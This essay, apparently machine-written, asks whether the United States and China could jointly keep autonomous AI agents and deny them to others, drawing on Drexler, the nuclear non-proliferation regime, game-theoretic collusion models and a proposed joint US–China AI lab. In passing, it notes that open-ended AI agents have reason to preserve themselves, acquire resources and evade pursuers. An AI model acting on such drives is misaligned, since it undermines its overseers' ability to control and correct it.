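# Whether rival great powers could jointly hold advanced AI agents and deny them to everyone else

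## What joint possession of AI agents by two rivals would mean

A great-power condominium over AI agents is an arrangement in which two rival states keep the most autonomous kind of advanced AI for themselves and work together to stop everyone else from getting it. The obvious pair is the United States and China. No such arrangement exists, and the talks the two countries held on AI in 2026 did not produce one, so any claim about how long it would last must rest on theory or on older cases, mainly the nuclear one. In this section, the *holders* are the states that keep the agents, and the *outsiders* are all the states, firms and groups that may not have them. *Denial* is whatever the holders do to keep outsiders from getting agents, such as controlling hardware exports, inspecting data centres, and threatening or punishing those who try.

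### Services and agents

The idea depends on a distinction between AI systems that have ambitions of their own and AI systems that provide services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI need not have such ambitions and could instead take the form of services. An AI service does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, and then stops. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but a developer who optimises it for quality and efficiency directs all that knowledge to translating and leaves none for scheming.

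An AI agent, by contrast, pursues open-ended goals over long periods, acting on its own. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, distinguish the two in much the same way, emphasizing whether the system works over a bounded or unbounded time. According to Drexler, an agent is worrying because of the kind of goal it has rather than how intelligent it is. A system with a goal of indefinite scope has reason to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities, because these help with almost any long-run aim. A system with an hour to finish a task would only waste time by doing them.

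Everyday usage blurs the distinction between agents and services, because companies sell as "agents" many programs that complete an assignment and then stop. Drexler counts stable, task-focused agents of that sort as services. The distinction is also not entirely reliable, since he leaves for further study the conditions under which systems built from services would avoid behaving like agents. He also expects human organisations that use services to pursue power and resources as hard as an agent would, so a state with no agents can still be a dangerous rival.

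The case for reserving agents for a few states starts from a weakness in a world of AI services. Good enough services can build new AI systems, and Drexler accepts that these would include agents unless somebody imposes constraints. Somebody therefore has to watch for forbidden agents and stop them. An enforcer might want agents of its own, since a hidden agent can plan for months and adapt to whatever its pursuers do. Everyone else could rely on services, and would lose little if Drexler is right that agents add little to what services can deliver.

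Drexler does not draw that conclusion in his chapters on strategy and world stability, and part of what he says there is a reason to doubt it. He describes a prepared world where AI services alone contain hostile agents. Designers would first test proposed defences against simulated attackers, with the simulations biased in the attackers' favour. Governments would then deploy the defences early and in large numbers, and maintain surveillance and physical security afterwards. Machines would handle split-second responses while humans chose the strategy at their own pace. If that works, the enforcers do not need agents, and they lose most of their public justification for being the only ones to have them. They would still have a private motive to keep them, because a state that suspects its rival of keeping agents will be reluctant to give up its own.

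### Condominium in law and in politics

In international law, a *condominium* is a territory that two or more sovereign states agree to rule together as equals, without dividing it into national zones. Lawyers have always recognised the form, but states have seldom used it. The arrangement depends on continuous cooperation and tends to become untenable once the states' agreement breaks down.

The New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, were an Anglo-French condominium, which cynics called the Pandemonium, from 1906 until independence in 1980. Settlers from both empires had arrived in the Pacific islands during the nineteenth century and petitioned for rule by one power or the other, but the two governments agreed on joint sovereignty. Most of the administration was duplicated. There were two health services, two school systems, two currencies and two sets of prisons, and a nominally single police force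 had two chiefs and two uniforms. Shared institutions required either the consent of both powers or a neutral party. The Joint Court had a British judge, a French judge and a president appointed by the King of Spain. Islanders were officially stateless, and to travel abroad they needed a document signed by both the British and the French resident commissioners.

Britain and France's joint rule of the New Hebrides was clumsy, but it lasted for more than seventy years. That is only weak evidence that rivals could share control of AI agents, because Britain and France were allies for most of the period and neither could have gained dominance over the other through anything it did in the islands.

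Scholars of international relations use "condominium" more loosely, to mean a shared job rather than shared territory. Hedley Bull (1977), in *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, lists "a great power concert or condominium" among the roles that great powers can play in keeping order. According to an essay on E-International Relations, Bull's great powers manage their relations with one another and also exploit their dominance over the rest of international society, jointly or alone. The holders of a condominium over AI agents would have to do both at once, keeping their own rivalry within limits while using their combined power to deny agents to everyone else.

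Rivalry does not by definition rule out joint possession. *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics* (Humphreys, 2017) builds an idealised model of a concert from the habits of consultation among the European powers after 1815. In this model, a concert needs at least two great powers that recognise each other as such. They need a concert because their interests compete, and they can form one because they also have some interests in common. War between them remains possible. They must also be able to rank their interests and give ground on some of them, which might be the hardest condition for two states that think everything else depends on AI.

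Other writers have weakened the idea further. Coral Bell used "condominium" to mean informal coordination in which states tacitly respect each other's spheres of interest, and The Fletcher Forum's *A Condominium Without Commitments* applies her usage to the United States and Russia. The National Interest's *Two Cheers for Yalta* discusses Brendan Taylor's idea of a "shadow condominium" between Washington and Beijing, which would appear in a deep crisis and fade once the danger had passed. A temporary arrangement would not be enough to keep AI agents from others, because an outsider can build or steal a system at any time. Here, "condominium" therefore means a continuous arrangement in which rival great powers jointly hold a privilege and jointly uphold it against others.

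Four other arrangements are easy to confuse with joint possession, or condominium. Under hegemony, one state would hold the agents and deny them to everyone else, including its main rival. *Major Power Rivalry and Condominium of Power* (Pitlo, 2021) sets out the China scholar David Shambaugh's seven models of future US–China relations, which also treat a hegemonic system and a condominium as separate. With spheres of influence, each power would make the rules in its own region and could supply agents to its *clients*, the outsiders that are allied to it or depend on it. In a condominium, supplying a client would be a breach. Mutual deterrence means only that each side refrains from attack for fear of retaliation. It places no limits on third parties, so two states can deter each other while their friends are arming. A universal ban would bind strong states as well as weak ones. The Treaty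 on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, is such a ban, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Parallel and pooled possession

"Jointly hold" can mean two things. In parallel possession, each rival has its own agents, on its own soil and under its own command, and the two cooperate only in denying agents to others. In pooled possession, the rivals share a single stock of agents, and nobody can use it unless both agree.

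Suppose two states choose the parallel form and start level, and each state's declared programme doubles in capability every six months. One state also runs a hidden programme in which the agents themselves speed up the research, so its capability doubles every four months. After two years, each declared programme has grown sixteenfold and the hidden one sixty-fourfold, which gives the cheating state a four-to-one lead that doesn't appear in the declared figures. These numbers are invented, but Drexler describes how applying AI to AI research could open a large gap between first and second place, and how a large gap could give the leader decisive strategic advantages. A *decisive advantage* is a lead big enough to let one holder dictate terms to the other.

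Drexler distinguishes abilities that are enormous by today's standards from abilities that are enormous compared with what everyone else has at the time. People often confuse the two, but only the second kind confers mastery. Two rivals that both held such abilities would have to stay roughly even with each other while staying far ahead of everyone else. To stay even, they would need inspectors or some other way for each side to see what the other is really running.

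Pooling the agents would, at least on paper, remove either holder's private lead, but it would also let each holder veto their use. For example, a company in a third country might be close to finishing a forbidden agent while its home government is a client of one holder. If the other holder wanted to use the pooled agents against the company's computers, the first could refuse, or ask for another month of inquiry, and the company could finish in that time. Each holder would then have learned that it cannot count on the pool when its own interests are at stake, which is a strong reason to start building private agents. A pool that deadlocks often enough would probably decay into parallel possession, with each holder knowing less about the other's agents.

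The New Hebrides combined parallel and pooled control. Britain and France each ran their own police and prisons but shared a court. The court could break ties because the king of Spain, a neutral monarch, chose its president. Spain abolished its monarchy in 1931, and when the last president retired in 1939, the post lapsed and the court lost its tie-breaker. It is hard to think of a party that Washington and Beijing would both trust to cast the deciding vote on the use of AI agents.

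Drexler mentions another design, intended for organisations rather than states, that divides complementary capabilities among several bodies so that each depends on the others and can see some of what they do. Two rivals might each keep half of what an agent needs to run. Cheating would then take longer, because the cheat would have to rebuild the missing half in secret, but either rival could still veto the agent's use.

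### Two ways for the arrangement to fail

Such an arrangement has *internal stability* when neither holder expects to gain by *defection*, which means arming a client, ceasing to enforce the denial, or secretly seeking a lead over the other. It has *external stability* when outsiders cannot or will not break the denial, and it can have either kind of stability without the other.

The two rivals could lose their exclusive hold on AI agents even if neither hid anything from the other or helped an ally acquire them. A laboratory in another country could publish the trained parameters of a strong system as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run, and somebody could turn it into an agent. The arrangement could also fail while still keeping agents from everyone else. If one holder discovered that the other had been running a hidden programme and started its own, the result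 would be an arms race between the only two states with agents, which may well be worse than the spread the arrangement was meant to prevent.

If a third country acquired an agent, it would be hard to tell whether one of the two rivals had supplied it. If an American ally had one, for example, Beijing would have to guess whether the ally had built it, stolen it or received it from the United States. Only the last would be a defection, but Beijing might respond as though the United States had defected even if it hadn't.

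"Cannot or will not" also covers two situations. Holders can make agents physically hard to get, or they can give outsiders a reason to go without. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, draws on research into many kinds of international agreement to argue that states comply more reliably with rules they regard as fair. A privilege for two is hard to present as fair, so its holders would probably have to offer outsiders something in return for their consent.

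### The nuclear precedent

The closest thing to a working precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to establish. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members gave up the right to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections to check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations towards disarmament (Article VI). *Durable institution under fire?* quotes the scholar William Walker, who described this arrangement as a "managed system of deterrence" for some and a "managed system of abstinence" for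 the rest. More than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. The members that abstained have long complained that the five have not kept their promise on disarmament, and that grievance drove the campaign for the later treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The NPT is an example of parallel possession, as the term is used above. Each nuclear power owns and commands its own arsenal, and the treaty does not limit how many weapons it may build against the others. There are three main views on whether two rivals could keep up a similar arrangement for AI agents. The most hopeful is that a shared interest in keeping others out is enough, even if the holders compete over everything else. A more demanding view is that only equals can share a privilege, so the arrangement lasts only as long as there is *parity*, a rough equality of capability between the holders.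 The pessimistic view is that rivalry between the holders will break the arrangement, because each will sooner or later see more to gain from arming a client state or pulling ahead than from honoring an agreement with its most dangerous competitor.

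## The view that a shared interest in keeping others out is enough

The most hopeful view of joint possession starts from the fact that two rivals that agree on little else can both be worse off when a third country gets a powerful weapon. On this view, the holders don't have to trust each other, as long as each would rather deny outsiders the weapon than let everyone have it, and sees that it can't do this without the other's help.

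The best-developed version of this view concerns nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used a game-theoretic model to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union jointly set up and enforced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews of work on nuclear history, Maddux and Macdonald (2017) describe the model as a merger of two older theories. According to the "grand bargain" theory, most countries gave up nuclear weapons willingly because they preferred this to a world full of nuclear states. According to the "cartel" theory, the nuclear states forced the rest to go without. Coe and Vaynman think each theory is incomplete. In their account, the superpowers had to collude to pressure the countries that would not otherwise comply, and this was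 feasible only because most countries needed no pressure.

### Why a superpower loses when its own allies arm

A superpower may have reason to let its allies acquire nuclear weapons. An ally that has them can do more to defend itself, and it gives the rival superpower one more enemy to plan for. The United States acted partly on this reasoning in the 1950s. As the historian Leopoldo Nuti recounts in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, the Eisenhower administration began to share some nuclear technology within NATO after a series of crises in 1956 and 1957, partly to prevent a fully independent European nuclear force.

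Coe and Vaynman argue that experience changed both superpowers' minds, citing France's quarrels with its NATO allies and China's conflict with the Soviet Union. An ally with its own weapons depends less on its patron's protection, so the patron has less leverage over it. The patron can also be pulled into the ally's crises. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on military strategy, lists Israel in 1973 and India and Pakistan after 1998 among the occasions when Washington had to step in to prevent dangerous nuclear signalling or use. It adds that an adversary might attack an American ally to stop it from finishing a bomb, drawing the United States into a war.

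These drawbacks might still be acceptable if the ally's weapons gave its patron a lasting edge over the other superpower. That depends on how the other superpower reacts. In a roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss why Washington came to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons even to its friends. Coe argues that if the United States had let its friends arm, the Soviet Union would have done the same. The new weapons on each side would have roughly cancelled out, and both superpowers would have lost influence over countries they used to lead.

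Suppose that by arming an ally, a superpower gains 2 points of strength against its rival but loses 1 point of influence over the ally. Taken alone, the move is worth making. But once the rival arms an ally of its own, that cancels the first superpower's gain in strength but not its loss of influence. Both superpowers end up 1 point worse off than if neither had armed anyone.

American officials did expect the Soviet Union to react like this. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons, and the Johnson and Nixon administrations shared the concern. Washington also feared that a South Korean bomb would prompt the Soviets or the Chinese to give one to North Korea. This is evidence of American fears rather than Soviet behavior. Israel did get nuclear weapons, and Egypt never has. That doesn't refute Coe, because Israel built its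 weapons against American objections, and Moscow may not have seen them as weapons the United States had given a client. Still, it suggests that a rival's retaliation is less automatic than the model requires.

Coe has another argument that the rival's reaction is what matters. Miller believes that the United States turned against all proliferation because China's first nuclear test, in 1964, convinced officials that each new nuclear state would lead several more to arm. If so, letting even a few allies arm would soon have produced many more nuclear states. But Miller also shows that after six other countries had acquired the bomb, the United States still managed to stop most of the rest. Coe replies that the spread must therefore have been fairly easy to stop, in which case the United States could have armed a few favoured allies and prevented it from going further. On Coe's account, the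 United States chose not to because the Soviet Union would have armed its own favoured allies too.

### Why neither superpower will enforce alone

Even if both superpowers want to stop the spread, each would rather have the other do the work. Coercing a country is expensive and loses goodwill, and it may push that country towards the rival superpower. Kaplow (2015) notes that most international security institutions have no formal mechanism for punishing states that break the rules, so punishment is left to whichever states are willing to do it.

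A power that enforces alone can also be exploited by its rival. If the United States had kept its friends from getting nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union supplied them to its own friends, the United States would have borne the full burden of enforcement and faced more nuclear-armed enemies. The Soviet Union had the same reason not to enforce alone, and no reason to help with a policy that let only American friends have the bomb. A committee chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, which President Johnson set up to review American policy, concluded that the United States could prevent proliferation only with Soviet collusion.

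The two superpowers also had influence over different countries. Miller found that American sanctions worked when the threat was credible and the target depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. A country that depended on Moscow instead would have had much less to fear from them. If Soviet pressure worked in a similar way, each superpower could more easily restrain its own dependents, and neither could have restrained every country by itself.

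A holder that could restrain a client may decide to help it instead. *Competition, Collusion, and Inclusion* (Bustamante 2024) argues that competition among insiders helps outsiders join elite international clubs, including the club of nuclear powers, because some insiders expect a newcomer's rise to improve their own position. Outsiders are kept out when the insiders collude.

A simple repeated game shows when two holders would resist that temptation. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Coe and Vaynman's model. In each round, both holders choose whether to enforce. If both do, each gets 3 points. If one secretly arms a client, it gets 5 points in that round and the other, which is still enforcing, gets 0. The other holder then finds out and stops enforcing, the arrangement collapses, and each gets 1 point a round from then on. Their combined score is highest when both enforce,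 at 6 points a round, compared with 5 in the round when one cheats and 2 after the collapse. Cheating is still tempting because the cheat gets 5 points in that round instead of 3.

Whether a holder gives in depends on its *discount factor*, usually written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a point in the next round is worth to the holder now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point today, and a point the round after is worth 0.81. A low discount factor can mean that a government is impatient, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose office soon, or that it doubts there will be a next round.

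A holder that always enforces, alongside another that does the same, gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). A holder that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1−δ). Enforcing is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

So enforcement holds if each holder values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating. The bottom is a holder's payoff in the round when it cheats minus its payoff in each round after the collapse. At a discount factor of 0.5, enforcing and cheating are both worth 6 points in total. At 0.8, enforcing is worth 15 points and cheating 9, while at 0.4 cheating is slightly better.

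The calculation assumes that the other holder discovers the breach after one round. If discovery takes two rounds, the cheat collects 5 points twice, and the discount factor has to be at least √0.5, or about 0.71, to deter cheating. If it takes three rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.79. Even holders with a strong shared interest would therefore need some way to check on each other. A slow inspection system could fail to deter governments from cheating when a faster one would succeed.

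Patience doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If each holder expects the other to stop enforcing, each does best to stop too, because enforcing alone brings no benefit. Neither side in the game can win the rivalry outright, but pessimists about joint possession argue that a decisive advantage would change the result.

### Why most outsiders have to comply willingly

Outsiders make no choices in the simple game, but they matter a great deal in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Two superpowers can coerce a handful of countries, but the burden of coercing dozens at once would outweigh the benefit. In Nuti's summary of their argument, coercion works only when there are "relatively few spoilers".

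Suppose that forty countries besides the two superpowers could build a weapon. Four want one whatever anyone else does, and the other thirty-six are content to go without as long as their neighbours do too. A world without further spread is worth 20 points a year to the superpowers together, and forcing one country to stop uses up 2 points a year. Stopping the four leaves them 12 points ahead. But if the superpowers begin to look unreliable and seven of the thirty-six start programmes as a precaution, stopping all eleven would use up 22 points a year, which is more than the superpowers gain, so they would do better to give up.

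Consent and coercion therefore support each other. Most countries abstain partly because they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbours from arming, which the superpowers can do because few countries try. Hal Brands, another contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, singles out this expectation as crucial. A government that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that it won't be at a disadvantage against similar countries. This mutual dependence also makes the arrangement fragile, because a few visible failures can frighten otherwise compliant countries.

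Outsiders also had better reasons to comply than fear of punishment. Each superpower protected many countries that had no nuclear weapons, and those countries could do without their own if they felt certain that "their" superpower would defend them against the other (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). The rivalry between the superpowers helped sustain the arrangement because it gave both of them a reason to protect their allies. A condominium over AI agents would probably need something similar. An American ally might accept having no agents of its own if American agents protected it from Chinese ones, but it would have to believe that the United States would use them on its behalf.

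Coe later studied how punishing one country affects others, in work with Eliza Gheorghe and Muhammet Bas that Vanderbilt University's ROCCA lab summarises. When a country breaks the rules, an enforcer can punish it, offer it something to comply again, or tolerate the breach. Punishment is often the most burdensome option for the enforcer, but it warns other countries what to expect. The three researchers argue that enforcers are more willing to punish when many other countries might soon break the rules too. In their statistical analysis, enforcers' responses appear to have had a stronger effect than other proposed causes on whether states later pursued the bomb. If the same holds for AI agents, the two holders should be strictest early, while many outsiders are still deciding whether to build them.

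### How well the evidence supports the model

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory by documenting how the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the NPT, and by using a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They report that these reactions support the theory's predictions. In Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, Coe later described a finding that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation to every state, including states that had never pursued nuclear weapons but that it suspected of being interested in them or able to build them.

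This is a useful test against the obvious alternative, that each superpower opposed its enemies' weapons and tolerated its friends'. Had the United States followed that policy, it would have stayed quiet when an ally held out against the treaty. However, a record of whether Washington objected does not show how much it was willing to give up. The political scientist Julia Macdonald suspects that the United States would have been tougher on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan if they had mattered less to its strategy, and President Carter's defence secretary said openly that Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme for the time being. The theory also requires Moscow to have behaved in the same way, and the finding covers only American policy.

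Coe and Vaynman conclude that the nuclear regime has substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies found otherwise. The findings may differ partly because comparing countries inside the treaty with countries outside it can hide the regime's effects. If the superpowers put pressure on both groups, membership may appear to make little difference even when the pressure greatly reduces proliferation. Counting punishments is also a poor way to measure how well enforcement works, because successful threats prevent the violations that would be punished.

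Scholars also disagree about what made the superpowers start to collude. Miller mainly credits China's 1964 nuclear test. Coe replies that the change had begun by 1961, after France's first test but before China's. The Kennedy administration then started to discourage allies from getting nuclear weapons, tried to persuade France to give up its own, and fitted American weapons in Europe with locks that gave Washington more control. Coe concedes that the administration later softened or reversed some of these steps. Nuti rejects both accounts and argues that the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing strategic parity with the United States. This argument is closer to the view that only equals can share a privilege.

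The dispute matters for AI agents because it affects when rival powers would begin to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers began to collude only after they had seen what nuclear weapons did to their own alliances. If Washington and Beijing had to learn in the same way, some of their clients would already have AI agents by the time the two governments agreed to deny them to everyone else. The nuclear regime survived a similar delay by accepting France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Accepting existing holders while excluding everyone else might be harder with AI agents, because an outsider that already had one could make copies.

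### The conditions for success, and the question of China

Applied to AI agents, the model and the repeated game suggest that a shared interest would be enough only if all of the following were true:

1. Each holder loses, on balance, when an outsider gets AI agents, even if the outsider is its own client.
2. Each holder expects the other to respond in kind if it arms a client.
3. Both holders take part in enforcement, and each can tell fairly quickly if the other has stopped.
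4. Most outsiders go without willingly, because they expect their own rivals to go without too.
5. The holders can stop the remaining outsiders at a cost they are prepared to pay.
6. Both holders expect the arrangement to last and care enough about its future benefits.

Macdonald finds the model convincing, but she points out that Coe and Vaynman designed it for a world with two superpowers. She cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a sign that the United States kept enforcing non-proliferation after the Cold War, but she thinks enforcement is a growing burden for one superpower. She also asks whether rising powers such as China will want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. She notes that Coe and Vaynman leave this question for future research.

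Later work on the nuclear regime gives some reason to worry. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes growing competition among the great powers as a threat to the whole system. Both works are about nuclear weapons, but Macdonald's question is even more important for AI agents. The nuclear regime already exists and might survive for a while out of habit if China did little to uphold it, whereas a condominium between the United States and China could not begin unless China wanted one.

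The first two conditions are the most useful for thinking about what China would want. In the Cold War, both superpowers led large alliances, so both stood to lose a lot of influence when their allies armed. China has far fewer formal allies than the United States. If AI agents spread to everyone, Washington might therefore lose more influence than Beijing, and some Chinese strategists could welcome a world in which American allies no longer needed American protection. But several of the countries most likely to build AI agents are American allies close to China, and Beijing would presumably rather they had none. It is hard to say which consideration would matter more to Beijing. The model works for two superpowers that lose roughly similar amounts, and the United States and China may not.

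The number of holders also matters. If there are only two, a holder that knows it hasn't armed a client can at least suspect the other. If a third joined, that holder might not know which of the others to blame, and each could hope that the other two would enforce the arrangement. A model with two enforcers would therefore be of little use in predicting whether the arrangement would last if it needed Russia, India or the European Union to join.

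### A joint American and Chinese AI laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, have applied a similar idea to AI. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that matched recent American ones, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was to collaborate. In April, they proposed in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two governments together run the best AI laboratory in the world.

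Goldstein and Salib start from the dangers of a race to build transformative AI. The winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and the loser could be annihilated if war broke out, so whichever country falls behind has a strong incentive to attack before its rival finishes. Goldstein and Salib think both countries would be safer if they got the technology at the same time, since the balance of power would then stay roughly as it was.

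The two countries could also avoid the race by agreeing not to build the technology, but Goldstein and Salib regard this as a nonstarter. A government that gives up some of its missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. Giving up advanced AI would mean losing the new medicines, scientific discoveries and wealth it might produce, and they expect these civilian benefits to matter even more than the military ones.

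The case for sharing rests on the fact that one country's use of an AI model doesn't prevent another's. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so if the United States developed a better model, it could let China catch up by sending a copy, and China could do the same in return. A country that shared its plutonium, by contrast, would have less left for itself. If each country always shared its best model with the other, neither would gain a decisive advantage from being first.

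Goldstein and Salib themselves raise the obvious objection that either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. A promise to share means little unless each country can tell what the other is holding back.

Their answer is to make the joint laboratory so good that no secret project could outdo it. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and recruit the best researchers from both with the highest pay and the most resources. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, and it would build up the world's largest stock of computing power. It would produce two versions of one base model, each tailored to one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power they use to run the models roughly equally, because a country with the best model but 10,000 times less computing power than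 its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

In the repeated game, the laboratory makes cheating less rewarding, because a country with a secret project would be competing against most of the world's best researchers and computers. This is a good answer if progress in AI depends mainly on the number of researchers and computers. It is weaker if a small team can make a large difference, because a secret project could start from the joint laboratory's latest model and improve it using what the country's own researchers had learned there. Goldstein and Salib welcome the exchange of ideas between the two countries' researchers, but a secret project would benefit from it too.

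The proposal also relies on promises that somebody would have to check. The joint laboratory stays ahead only if both governments put most of their resources into it, and a government that kept back a tenth of its chips would have no reason to say so. Inspectors might find a large hidden data centre more easily than a hidden model, so the laboratory could make cheating easier to control, but it wouldn't eliminate it.

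The joint laboratory would mix pooled and parallel control, as the government of the New Hebrides did. The two countries would develop AI together, but each would run its own version. The advantage is that neither could veto the other's use of AI in a crisis. But each could keep improving its version in private, which could reopen the gap between the two after the joint work was done.

Goldstein and Salib appeal to a different shared interest from the one in Coe and Vaynman's model. They recall that when Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985, Reagan asked whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed. They see powerful AI as a comparable threat, both because it may be hard to control and because the other superpower may get it first. They do not propose denying the laboratory's models to other countries. Two states could accept their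 whole argument and still let allies have copies, so the proposal would amount to a condominium only if the states also agreed to deny the models to everyone else.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, as summarised in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, wants an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would drop its controls on selling advanced chips to China, and the two countries would adopt a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. He argues that chip controls can't stop China because its companies rent data centres abroad, combine older chips and quickly copy American advances. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, sees a converging interest in overseeing the most capable open-weight models, which would be among the hardest things for two holders to deny to everyone else. But a shared interest in oversight falls well short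 of an agreement to keep AI agents for themselves.

Many who favour cooperation want much less. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices, leaving export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. A joint laboratory would require the two governments to settle at least two of those questions at the outset, since they would have to share models and computing power.

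Goldstein and Salib insist on dividing computing power equally, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared interest is enough. If a common fear of war and uncontrolled AI could hold the arrangement together by itself, it wouldn't matter much whether one side could run somewhat more copies than the other. They evidently think it would matter, because an unequal split could give one country the dominance that the laboratory is supposed to prevent.

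## The view that only equals can share a privilege

Goldstein and Salib want equality in computing power, and the more demanding view of joint possession makes that equality the main condition. It holds that two rivals won't work together to deny AI agents to others until each can badly hurt the other, however much they fear the spread of those agents.

### Why each side would wait

A state that is well ahead has little reason to give up its advantage by sharing. Joint denial would require it to let its rival keep AI agents, reveal something about its own agents, and consult the rival before acting against a third country. While its lead lasts, it can do much of the work of keeping agents from other countries, including the rival, by itself, so it may not need the rival's promise to cooperate.

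A state that is behind has a different reason to refuse. Chip controls and data-centre inspections can keep agents from outsiders, but the leader can also use them to hold back its rival. If China helped run worldwide chip controls while still short of advanced chips, it would strengthen a system that also kept China behind. It would do better to catch up first and then help shut the others out.

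Both calculations change once each state can do the other serious harm. The leader can no longer rely on its lead for safety, and the laggard has less to fear from an agreement that freezes things as they are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), sets out how this works between nuclear powers. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation, and I the up-front cost of the attack. A state that is safe if it waits is indifferent between striking and waiting when

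πV − (1−π)D − I = 0,

which gives a threshold of

V* = (I + (1−π)D)/π.

The state attacks only if the prize is worth more than V*. Suppose it would lose 5 by attacking and another 100 if the enemy retaliated. If the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, V* is (5 + 0.5 × 100)/0.5 = 110. If the chance is one in ten, V* rises to 950. If the enemy can't retaliate at all, the loss from retaliation, D, is zero, and with an even chance of success V* is 10.

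The formula requires retaliation to be likely and painful, which a much smaller arsenal may be able to achieve. Writers on parity often treat rough equality of capability as the same thing as *mutual vulnerability*, in which each side can do the other unacceptable damage. Much of the argument for waiting until rivals are equal supports waiting only until both are vulnerable.

### Nuti's account of the 1960s

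Leopoldo Nuti makes the historical case for this view in *Article Review Forum 68*. He asks why Washington went from sharing nuclear weapons with its allies to colluding with Moscow against their spread. He doubts Coe and Vaynman's answer, that the superpowers had learned how troublesome nuclear-armed allies could be. He thinks French and Chinese behaviour mattered, but that the main cause was that the Soviet Union gradually reached strategic parity with the United States.

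In the 1950s, the United States wanted to strengthen the Atlantic alliance and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. While its own territory was out of reach of attack, it could put the alliance first. It made sense to station American missiles on allied soil, and perhaps to give the allies some control over them. But in 1960, a congressional committee inspecting American bases in Europe found that American control of some weapons had already become dangerously weak.

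Once the Soviet Union could strike the United States, a war that began in Europe could destroy American cities, and preventing war took priority over strengthening the alliance. According to Nuti, Washington and Moscow learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba how dangerous the world had become and how much it mattered to centralise command of the American arsenal. Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, had foreseen the change but concluded that the United States should instead help its European allies acquire nuclear weapons to keep the Soviet Union under pressure, which Washington thought too risky to consider.

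Moscow worried most about West Germany. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found a Soviet diplomat saying that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. The two superpowers therefore needed to stabilise Europe, which depended mainly on keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. Nuti regards non-proliferation as partly a result of this settlement rather than its cause.

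Nuti's explanation accounts for why sharing weapons came to seem so much more dangerous to Washington, which trouble with allies does not explain. But besides parity, he also mentions the rapid spread of nuclear technology, especially to China and India, and the growing number of friends, such as France, whom Washington could not trust. All of this happened within a few years, so the order of events can't show how much of the change was due to Soviet strength. Nuti also doesn't separate parity from vulnerability. He attributes the change to Soviet weapons being able to reach the United States, which would have worried Washington well before the two arsenals were equal.

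### Two essays on parity in AI

In 2026, two essays applied the nuclear analogy to the United States and China. China Books Review's *Before parity* responds to Mythos, an AI model that its developer, the American company Anthropic, described as exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. The essay argues that if China is now in the Soviet Union's position, the two countries can't have a credible conversation about governance and control until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It says Washington should use the time until then to shape the rules on the assumption that China will catch up, and should neither rush to exploit the American lead nor offer too much cooperation too early.

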